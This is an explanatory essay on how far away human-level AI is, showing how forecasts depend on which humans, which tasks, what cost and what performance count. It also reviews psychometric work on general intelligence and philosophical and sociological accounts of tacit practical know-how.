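# How far away is human-level AI? Why the answer depends on what is meant by intelligence and competence

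## What is being asked when someone asks how far away human-level AI is?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people by some stated standard. A broad version of it is most commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have argued for decades about when it will arrive, and in September 2026 informed people disagreed about whether it already had, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagreed. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, he was confident that people would find trivial things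 that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

Most systems in this debate are built on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word by training on an enormous body of text, and has learned a good deal about the world in the process. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms and testing software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare systems with one another and with people who have taken the same test.

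### What a forecast consists of

A timeline forecast needs an event and, for each year, a probability that the event will have happened by then. The median date is the first year in which that probability reaches 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey figures in which AI experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A one-in-ten chance by 2027 is a serious chance of early arrival, although people often take "2047" to mean that the experts expect nothing before the 2040s. Half of the probability lies after 2047 or on "never". Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree sharply about the next five years. Someone who thinks the event has only a 40% chance of ever happening has no median date.

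Public argument about AI forecasts mostly concerns the probabilities and less often the event being forecast, although nobody can score a forecast unless the event is clear. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859, is a clear event. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community around Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, verified the result. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who said that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. If so, they were clearly off by about nine years. But if someone had forecast that AGI would arrive in 2035, then after Astra, Brockman would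 call that forecast too late and Walsh would call it still open, and no proof checker can settle their disagreement.

### Where the target came from

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing avoided this difficulty by replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. According to Aguilera Briones, he did so because the underlying concept resisted definition. In the game, a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to decide which is the person. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell. The game may be a flawed measure of thought, but it gives forecasters an event that either happens or doesn't.

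OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Machines had already beaten the world's best players at chess (1997) and Go (between 2015 and 2017), and each time the feat soon stopped counting as proof of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real" intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition, to keep something for themselves. A kinder reading is that people had treated chess as a stand-in for thinking in general, and learned that it was a poor one when a machine could win at chess and do nothing else. Both have probably happened, and a forecaster can't tell in advance which of today's tests will also stop counting as proof of intelligence once a machine passes them.

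The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and others came up with it independently in the early 2000s and used it to describe the goal of their small research community. They emphasized "general" to distinguish that goal from programs that did one thing well. They attached no special importance to the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and they expected machines to surpass it.

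Companies then adopted the term and tied investments and contracts to it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would support building AGI. Under the companies' revised agreement of October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI declares AGI, and a panel of independent experts must verify the declaration. Forecasters also wrote their own definitions because they needed an event to ask about. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence, consciousness, or a soul. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they were not very good.

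### What "human-level" leaves open

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded in Information Age with questions that began "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Anyone who forecasts human-level AI assumes answers to such questions, usually without stating them.

The answer depends partly on which humans "human-level" refers to. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, members of the public average 60%, but each puzzle has been solved by at least two people within two attempts, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A system that scored 80% would beat the typical person but fall well short of what people can do collectively. The benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts test-takers into unfamiliar games without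 instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs both benchmarks, collected data from 458 people for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed that level. This excludes players who gave up, so the baseline describes a somewhat more capable group than the word "people" suggests. Other forecasters have in mind a well-educated adult, a practising expert, or the best person alive. The Riemann proof belongs with the last of these, since every mathematician who had tried to prove the hypothesis had failed.

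The range of tasks matters just as much. OpenAI's charter specifies "most economically valuable work". AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, records a stricter wording from surveys of AI researchers, in which machines must do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every" can be too strict to be useful. If a few diners will always prefer a human waiter, AI never fully competes for that job, but this makes almost no difference to the world. "Most" is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what to count. Johnson objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that it leaves out care and ethical judgement. A forecaster who worries about AI speeding up its own development might count only one occupation, AI research.

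Some forecasters define human-level AI only by the work a person can do at a screen, which may leave out hairdressers, plumbers and nurses. Others include all occupations, so by their definition AI won't reach human level until robots can do physical work too.

The answer also depends on how well an AI must perform to count as human-level. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. If those haircuts aren't human-level, AI could displace all human workers without ever being human-level. If they are, it is hard to say how much worse a haircut could get before it stopped counting. Benchmark scores raise the same problem. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra completed 72.6% of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% of AutomationBench,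 a test of automating work that takes many steps. Whether 72.6% is good enough depends on how often people fail at the same tasks and how much damage a failure does.

A model's harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions, can change a score more than a new model does. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum effort setting with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and its best score with that harness, at another setting, was 99.9%. One argument for the second harness is that a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize prefers the first for comparing companies' models because every model gets the same one, and it expects a future AGI to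 manage with it. The human players had no scratch pad and no way to run code.

Finally, a forecaster may be predicting either the first working system or its wide use. Researchers in the surveys were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", but an economist who wants to know when wages will change needs a date for wide use. Even the first working system can be hard to date from outside. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations before its ordinary customers. Within days of the AGI claims, it also disclosed a proposed solution to another famous mathematical problem, which it credited to a stronger model that it had kept internal. The AGI Society warns against adding such feats together, because a single system may not be able to do everything that several can do between them.

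### At any cost, or at human cost

Whether an AI counts as human-level can also depend on what it costs to run. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and any speed from AI that can replace a human, meaning it is as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations. A machine that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would be only the first kind. It would alarm governments and might already be able to acquire resources illicitly, but it would not take anybody's job. Mass unemployment, very fast economic growth and a rapid legitimate expansion of AI research would all require the cheaper machine.

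The wait for a machine to match human cost depends on how expensive the first one is and how fast the price falls. If the price halves every year, a system that costs ten times as much as a person reaches human cost in a little over three years, and one that costs a thousand times as much takes about ten. AI Impacts observed that few AI applications cost more than ten times what a human does, which suggests a short wait. It declined to rely on this because some do cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person.

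"Human cost" is also ambiguous. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that the electricity to run a brain for the same time would cost 0.067 cents a game. The first figure is roughly 19,000 times the second. Employers care about the wage when deciding whom to hire, so the wage is the right comparison for forecasts about jobs. The electricity figure measures physical efficiency, and machines could replace every worker in the economy while still being less efficient than the brain.

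### Why there is no single level

Machines have a jagged profile of abilities, far above the human level at some tasks and far below it at others. They therefore pass people at different tasks in different years, not all at once on a single scale, as the word "level" suggests. They passed people at chess in 1997 and settled the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If a forecaster takes "human-level" to mean better than people at something, the date is long past. If it means better than people at everything, the date depends only on the last task at which machines pass people. By then, machines will have been superhuman at many other tasks, perhaps for decades, which is why AI Impacts expects the first system to meet the "everything" standard to look very superhuman.

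Some people in the industry still reason from a single scale. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that after the Riemann proof Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that AI had now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. The argument works only if the tasks that people find hardest are also the hardest for machines. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, gives driving as a counterexample in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He points out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, does not exist despite billions of hours of training data. His critics replied that the teenager had 17 years of experience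 beforehand and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Those cars do so only on some roads, which doesn't refute a claim about all of them. Wang also grants that fields other than mathematics need their own knowledge, context and know-how. That concession undermines most of his conclusion, since a machine without the know-how for a job cannot do it, however clever it is.

Human abilities look even only because we use them as the standard. Measured against a machine, people would look uneven too, because they forget most of what they read and are bad at long multiplication.

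Whether an AI system counts as human-level can depend on which humans it is compared with and whether cost matters. Suppose a firm tests an AI system on 100 sets of monthly accounts. The system gets 80 right and costs $400 a set. A typical bookkeeper gets 75 right and charges $250 a set, and the best bookkeeper in town gets 95 right.

| What the forecaster means by human-level | Human mark | The system | Result |
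|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as a typical bookkeeper, at any cost | 75 right | 80 right | Pass |
| As accurate as the best bookkeeper, at any cost | 95 right | 80 right | Fail |
| As accurate as a typical bookkeeper, at that bookkeeper's price | 75 right at $250 a set | 80 right at $400 a set | Fail |

Suppose three forecasters, one for each row, agree on every fact about the system and on how it will change. They all expect its price to halve within a year and its accuracy to rise by five sets a year. Yet the first reports that human-level bookkeeping is already here, the second expects it in three years, and the third expects it next year.

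## What do psychologists mean by human intelligence, and does it include practical competence?

Most psychologists use the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to reason and learn, which psychologists have tried to measure for more than a century. This capacity is broader than any one skill. It helps a bookkeeper prepare monthly accounts, handle an angry client and understand a new tax law, while a test on monthly accounts measures only the first of these. Intelligence in this sense makes it easier to become good at practical work, but it doesn't include being good at it. For example, a brilliant physicist who has never wired a house isn't yet competent to do so.

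Book knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words and examiners can check, such as facts, rules and definitions. Practical competence is the ability to get a task done under real conditions, with unclear goals, missing information and consequences. Intelligence tests test some book knowledge, such as the meanings of words, but they don't require anyone to complete a real task.

### How psychologists get from test scores to g

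The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, asked whether children who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. He ranked boys at a preparatory school by their examination results in four subjects, by how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and by their musical talent. He calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the boys come in the same order in both rankings and 0 means a boy's place in one ranking does not help predict his place in the other.

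| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on the common factor* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* | *0.65* |

The correlations were all positive, so boys who did well in classics also tended to do well in mathematics and, more surprisingly, at telling apart two nearly identical musical notes. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many other sets of mental tests, and it is among the most reliable results in their field.

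The bottom row comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few unseen quantities that could account for many correlations. Here one quantity is nearly enough. Each measure has a loading, which is its correlation with the unseen quantity. If that quantity were the only thing two measures had in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their loadings. For English and pitch, 0.80 times 0.67 is 0.54, the same as the correlation in the table. For classics and mathematics, the product is 0.72 and the measured correlation is 0.70. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06.

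Psychologists call this common quantity the general factor, or g. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in the boys' scores that g accounts for, which is about 92% in classics and 42% in music. On a typical modern test, g accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences among people. Tests load more heavily on g when people have to manipulate information in their heads. For instance, repeating a string of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards.

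An IQ score combines the results of many tests to estimate where a person stands on g compared with other people. The average is 100, and about 3% of Americans score above 130. The score has to be relative because g is a pattern in how people differ. If everyone were equally clever, there would be no g, although everyone could still reason.

### Common sense at the village school

Spearman also studied ability outside the classroom. At a village school, he tested how well 24 children could distinguish sounds, lights and weights. One person graded the same children's cleverness at school, and two others graded their common sense. The sensory tests correlated 0.36 with school cleverness and 0.39 with common sense, and he concluded that the two were "not very different criteria".

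He then corrected for errors of measurement. A careless measurement weakens any correlation, so he divided the observed correlation by a number that reflects how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree:

*corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(agreement among measurements of A × agreement among measurements of B)*

The sensory tests correlated 0.38 on average with the gradings of intelligence. The gradings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests correlated 0.25 with one another. The formula gives 0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. A real correlation can't exceed 1, and he settled on 1 after checking the figure by a second method. Using similar corrections, he estimated that common sense correlated 0.98 with general intelligence, higher than any other ability he measured except classics.

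That figure, which would make practical good sense almost the same thing as g, deserves little trust. It rests on only 24 children, and a large correction also magnifies any errors in the raw numbers. The graders may have credited children with sense because they knew them to be clever, though Spearman considered this risk and thought it slight. Most importantly, the graders gave only their impressions, and nobody watched the children do anything practical. By Spearman's own account, an impression of a child's brightness was a less reliable sign than the child's rank in arithmetic.

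Spearman, who discovered g, also thought it was only one ingredient of success in a job. Critics of public examinations complained that high marks in Greek syntax did not show whether a man could command troops. Spearman replied that psychologists should measure general intelligence accurately, and then find out how much it mattered for a given post alongside instruction, force of will, honesty and zeal.

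### Why the correlations need not come from one ability

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted the correlations but explained them differently. He supposed that the mind contains very many independent elements and that each test draws on some of them. If there are 100 equally important elements and two tests each draw on 50 at random, the tests will share about 25, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Every pair of such tests will correlate positively, and a factor analyst will find a general factor even though no general ability exists.

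McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, separates two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical factor, which anyone can extract from a suitable set of test scores. Theoretical g is whatever in the brain produces that factor, and nobody has identified it yet. People who say "g is real" often have good evidence for the statistical factor but only assume that the brain mechanism exists.

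### Reasoning afresh and using what one has learned

A single factor also hides a difference that matters a great deal for practical work. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided adult ability into two kinds, fluid and crystallized. Fluid ability is the power to see relations between things, familiar or not. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field. People first acquire these habits by using fluid ability, and can later exercise them without fresh insight.

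In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) used the two men's letters to show that Cattell took much of this from Donald Hebb, who studied patients with brain injuries and called the two kinds intelligence A and B. Hebb noticed that people may need intellectual power to do something well the first time but not to keep doing it well. For example, an apprentice electrician has to reason out why a circuit keeps tripping. After thirty years, the same electrician may recognise the fault at once, even if they now find new puzzles harder.

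Crystallized ability, as Cattell described it, therefore seems to cover a lot of practical competence, including the electrician's judgement, which is a long-established habit in a particular field. But the usual tests mostly measure the part of crystallized ability that people can put into words. The narrow abilities that *Intelligence across humans and machines* places under it include vocabulary, general verbal information, grammar, listening and fluent speech. An electrician who can find any fault in a house but has a small vocabulary would get little credit on these tests.

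According to McGrew, some researchers now want to widen the concept again to include expertise in particular fields. That would bring it closer to Cattell's wording, but it would also make testing much harder. A psychologist can give everyone the same vocabulary list, but comparing an electrician's expertise with a nurse's would require two different tests and a way to put the scores on one scale.

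### The map of abilities

The most widely used map of mental abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. It has three layers. At the top is g. In the version that *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes, there are about eight broad abilities below it:

- comprehension and knowledge, the current name for crystallized ability
- fluid reasoning
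- working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it
- learning efficiency
- retrieval fluency, or how readily a person can call things up from memory
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed

The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction and knowledge of words. The number of broad abilities varies by version, and *Giftedness* gives 16 for a later one.

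The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew, who knew both John Horn and John Carroll, recounts that in 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded them to accept a joint label because two teams of test developers needed a common vocabulary. Both men were annoyed once people took the label to mean a single theory. Carroll put g at the top and suspected that it had a biological basis, though he conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Horn thought g was only a statistical abstraction and left it out. Cattell preferred several general capacities to one.

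Critics have also called the evidence circular, because test authors designed their tests around the theory and then used scores from those tests to confirm it. McGrew, one of those authors, accepts that this was a fair complaint in the early years. He cites later work on more than 3,900 people and six test batteries, in which the theory's classification held up for 65 of 66 tests. That is good evidence that the theory classifies existing tests correctly.

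Factor analysis is weak evidence that the list of abilities is complete, because it can only find abilities that at least some of the tests require. If no test asks people to calm a furious customer or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing, the analysis will not find those abilities, even if they are real. Practical competence is not one of the eight broad abilities. Parts of it do appear among the narrower ones. *Intelligence across humans and machines*, for example, lists mechanical knowledge and knowledge of how people behave under knowledge of particular domains. But someone can know how engines work and still be unable to start one on a cold morning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which bases a score for AI systems on CHC theory, states that the score does not measure specialised, economically valuable know-how.

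### "Not merely book learning"

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 researchers, defines intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson prepared it because she thought critics of *The Bell Curve*, a bestselling book about IQ and American society, were misrepresenting her field. The researchers wrote that intelligence "is not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts." They also described it as catching on, making sense of things and figuring out what to do.

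By her own account, she invited 131 academics to sign, gave them only a few days and allowed no changes to the text. A hundred replied in time, and 48 of them declined. Seven of those said the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons, such as disliking the format or fearing for their funding. Only four disputed the concept of general intelligence. However, she drew many of the names from specialists in testing, including the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence*, so the replies can't show whether the statement was mainstream in psychology as a whole. The statement also lent support to the book's claim that genes might partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups. Mainstream science now regards that claim as discredited, but the definition of intelligence doesn't depend on it.

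The signatories held that IQ is strongly related to success in education and military training, moderately related to social competence and only modestly related to obeying the law. They also held that a high IQ helps more as situations become more "novel, ambiguous, changing, unpredictable, or multifaceted". They considered it generally necessary in management and the professions, a considerable advantage in clerical work, police work and the crafts, and less of an advantage in unskilled work. If they are right, general intelligence is more useful when real tasks are messy and uncertain, and the common view that clever people are helpless in practical matters is misleading as a general rule.

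But Gottfredson and her co-signatories also called experience, special talents, physical capabilities and certain personality traits important, and "sometimes essential", for many jobs. In their view, general intelligence is distinctive because it transfers between different kinds of work. Ten years on a fishing boat teach a person a lot about fishing but little about accounting, while the ability to learn quickly helps with both.

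They added that some scholars call these other traits "intelligences" too. This raises a factual question about whether people have a practical ability that carries over from one job to another. If, among people of equal IQ and equal experience, those who were good at running a shop were also good at running a hospital ward, that would be evidence for such an ability. If skill at the shop predicted nothing about the ward, each job would have its own know-how. To find out, researchers would have to measure how people perform at several kinds of real work, because pencil-and-paper tests cannot settle the question.

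They would also have to choose the people carefully. The signatories point out that graduate students have already been selected for high IQ and so differ less in it, which makes other influences look larger. A study of successful managers might likewise find that IQ hardly predicts who does best, even though few of them would have become managers without a high IQ.

### What schooling does to the scores

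Some scientists doubt that the tests measure a general capability. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that IQ tests reflect current cultural values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus classes, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors. Humanity has accumulated more knowledge, and schools teach computation where children once learned to grow food.

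Cattell, who worked in the field himself, had the same concern. He and his colleagues wrote a person's score as a sum, which Brown reproduces. Its terms include inherited ability, the effect of upbringing on that ability, how close the person's culture is to the test's, how familiar they are with tests, how motivated they are that day, and chance. Two people with the same general ability can therefore get different scores. Cattell designed a "culture-free" test without words to reduce the problem. When his group compared American-born and immigrant children on this test and three others, one of the others was less affected by culture than his.

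The 1994 signatories answered that tests using only shapes and very simple ideas, such as "many" and "few", measure the same intelligence as vocabulary tests, and that IQ predicts outcomes equally well for all native-born, English-speaking Americans, whatever their race or class. The second answer addresses a different complaint from Lupyan's. If a test and the outcomes it predicts both reflect one society's priorities, the test can predict those outcomes very well and still measure something that another society would hardly care about. This may not matter much to an American employer, but it matters more to anyone who treats the score as a measure of mind in general, as people do when they apply human tests to machines.

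Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further in the same article, saying there is no such thing as general intelligence. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities work against each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing quickly, and for the same reason they are poor at long-term planning. This is a good argument against a single ability that does everything, but a weaker one against g, because the correlations behind g concern how people of similar age compare with one another. The best planners in a class of ten-year-olds can also be its fastest learners, even if ten-year-olds as a group plan worse than adults.

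### Patients whose scores did not fall

In the late 1930s, Hebb examined people in Montreal after brain surgery for epilepsy and found a more troubling case for intelligence tests. Brown describes a 27-year-old man, K.M., from whom the surgeon Wilder Penfield had removed both frontal lobes. His IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 after, and he scored in the normal range on other tests. Hebb and Penfield did not believe that anybody could lose so much of their brain without harm. They suggested looking for the damage in how such patients learned in social situations, adapted to drastic change, showed initiative and organised their own affairs.

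These are roughly what practical competence requires, but intelligence tests barely measure them. The examiner chooses the problem, explains it, and says when to start and stop, so a person who could no longer decide what to do each day might still answer every question.

Hebb and Penfield only suspected this, however. K.M. often did better on the tests after the operation than before. Relief from his seizures may explain some of the improvement, as may familiarity with the tests, since they tested him up to four times afterwards. The case shows that two expert observers were unsure whether a man with a normal IQ score could run his own life. It doesn't show how often high scores and practical helplessness occur together in healthy people, and the positive correlations among human abilities suggest that large gaps are uncommon.

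### Why the inference fails for machines

Those correlations let people make useful guesses about one another. In the table above, classics and mathematics correlate at 0.70. If both sets of marks are converted to the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and the same spread, the best guess for a boy who scores 130 in classics is that he will score 121 in mathematics, because 0.70 times his 30 points above average is 21. The guess works because he resembles the boys who supplied the data. A language model does not resemble them, so we cannot use the table to infer its marks in mathematics from its marks in classics.

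The guess can fail even for a person whose brain is unusual enough. Hebb observed that a child's various abilities mature at about the same rate, which makes a single level of intelligence a useful idea, but a brain injury can impair some abilities more than others. Brown describes another of Hebb's patients, R.M., who had lost part of his right temporal lobe. He scored well above average on verbal tests and below average on nonverbal ones, one of which he failed completely. Hebb remarked that the man's high verbal score, manner and conversation might have convinced an examiner that his intelligence was intact. People who judge a chatbot by how well it talks can easily make the same mistake.

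AI systems can have far more uneven abilities than R.M. did. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile would be a remarkable neurological case. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) contrasts such profiles with the human pattern, in which people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Fourati also warns that an average can hide a complete failure in one ability.

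A machine can also get the same test score as a person without being able to do what that person can do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that exams such as the SAT and the bar exam can't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. Cattell's sum helps to explain this, because one of its terms is familiarity with tests. Familiarity usually adds only modestly to a person's score, since nobody has read every past paper, but it could account for most of a language model's score.

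Testers can give the same set of tests to many models and look for a general factor among the models, but they will have to be careful about what produced any factor they find. In one small series of Spearman's experiments, people with sharper senses appeared to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39, because age was distorting both measures. Once he allowed for age, the correlation became 0.41. Among language models, size and the amount of training could have a similar influence. If larger models are better at everything, scores on different tests will correlate positively across a mixed group of large and small models, much as reading and running speed would in a school that tested its six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together.

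Deliberate specialisation can instead make correlations between abilities look weaker. Studies at Columbia University had found weaker correlations than Spearman's, which he attributed to students concentrating on the subjects they needed. AI companies also choose which skills to train, so correlations between skills across their models partly reflect what the companies think customers will pay for.

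A general factor among models would also not reflect abilities that they all lack, because factor analysis uses only differences in scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study scored zero on that test, its correlations with other tests would be undefined, and the analyst would have to leave it out.

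## Can a machine trained on text acquire practical know-how?

A language model learns mostly from what people have written. If practical competence consists of facts and rules that people can write down, a model trained on enough text should become competent, but if it consists of something else, text may never be enough. Philosophers and sociologists debated this long before language models existed, and their theories predict different failures for such a machine.

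### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. Suppose a chess player consults a rule before each move. She can choose and apply that rule well or badly. If doing this well requires consulting a second rule, then using the second rule well requires a third, and so on, and she never gets to move. At some point she has to act well without consulting a rule. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is an ability, which people mostly acquire through practice, and is different from knowing facts.

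Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use a fact without consulting it. Someone who walks through a door relies on the fact that turning the handle opens it, without first reciting this to herself. If facts can guide action directly, the regress never starts, and know-how could be a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

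That condition seems too easy to meet, because anybody can point at a passing cyclist and say "that is a way for me to ride". Stanley and Williamson answered that Hannah must know the fact under what they called a practical mode of presentation. Critics object that this is just Ryle's ability under another name. The dispute matters less than it seems for testing a machine, because both sides agree that a person who has memorised a cycling manual and falls off at once lacks something. They disagree about whether the missing thing is a fact.

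Ryle's regress was a worry for early AI because programmers tried to write down the rules of skilled work. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 argument that they would fail, since skill rests on bodily know-how that rules cannot capture. Training a language model instead adjusts billions of numbers, and the model does not look up a rule before producing each word. Ryle's argument therefore doesn't rule out know-how in such a machine, but it does show that a machine's ability to recite the rules is poor evidence that it can follow them, so testers have to watch it do the task.

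### What experts leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that experts could not write down everything they know. He pointed out that people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but usually cannot say how. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He also observed that a pianist falters when he starts attending to his fingers. Knowledge that people show in skilled action but have not put into words, or cannot, is called tacit knowledge. Psychologists, notably Robert Sternberg, have tried to measure some of it with written questions about how to handle situations at work.

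If Polanyi is right, a machine trained only on what experts say about their work will miss part of their know-how, which a machine trained on what they do might capture.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None got it working from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain one reason. The laser used a heavy capacitor about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and run a wire from it up to the laser's top electrode. The wire was then so long that its inductance, or resistance to sudden changes in current, was too high for a device that works in rapid pulses. Scientists who had spent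 time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They could do this without understanding why it mattered. People described the difference in terms of inductance and wrote it down only later.

The diagram was correct, but it omitted the wire's length because nobody yet knew that the length mattered. Collins (2010) later distinguished this kind of tacit knowledge from two others, and on his account each kind has different implications for machines.

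| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why it is not on paper | Example | Implication for a machine that learns from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has written it down yet, or its holders don't know that others need it | Keeping the laser's wire short | It can learn this once somebody writes it down |
| Somatic | It depends on how human bodies and brains work | Balancing on a bicycle | Text won't provide it, but engineers may build a machine that does the same thing |
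| Collective | It belongs to a community's practices and changes with them | Cycling in traffic, where customs differ between countries | It won't have this in the foreseeable future |

People eventually write relational knowledge down, but Collins and Thorne point out that new work keeps producing more of it. A model that has read everything about last decade's lasers will still lack the tricks for this year's that nobody has written down yet.

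### Perception and movement

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals see and move very well because natural selection has been improving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they have not evolved to do it well.

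An extreme illustration of Moravec's observation came in 2026. According to Chuma and colleagues, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample, announced in July, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Yet Yann LeCun pointed out that no car could drive itself everywhere a person can. Moravec's explanation has held up less well than his observation. Vision is as ancient as movement, yet machines now routinely recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example.

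The supply of training examples explains the pattern better. The internet contains enormous numbers of pictures, proofs and computer programs, but hardly any records of what a hand feels as it turns a stiff key. Robot companies therefore have to make their own examples, often by having people steer robots through household jobs. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a model trained partly on such examples could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, although it still made mistakes. If a lack of data is the main obstacle, machines could acquire physical skill sooner than a simple reading of Moravec suggests, once enough robots are working and recording what happens to them.

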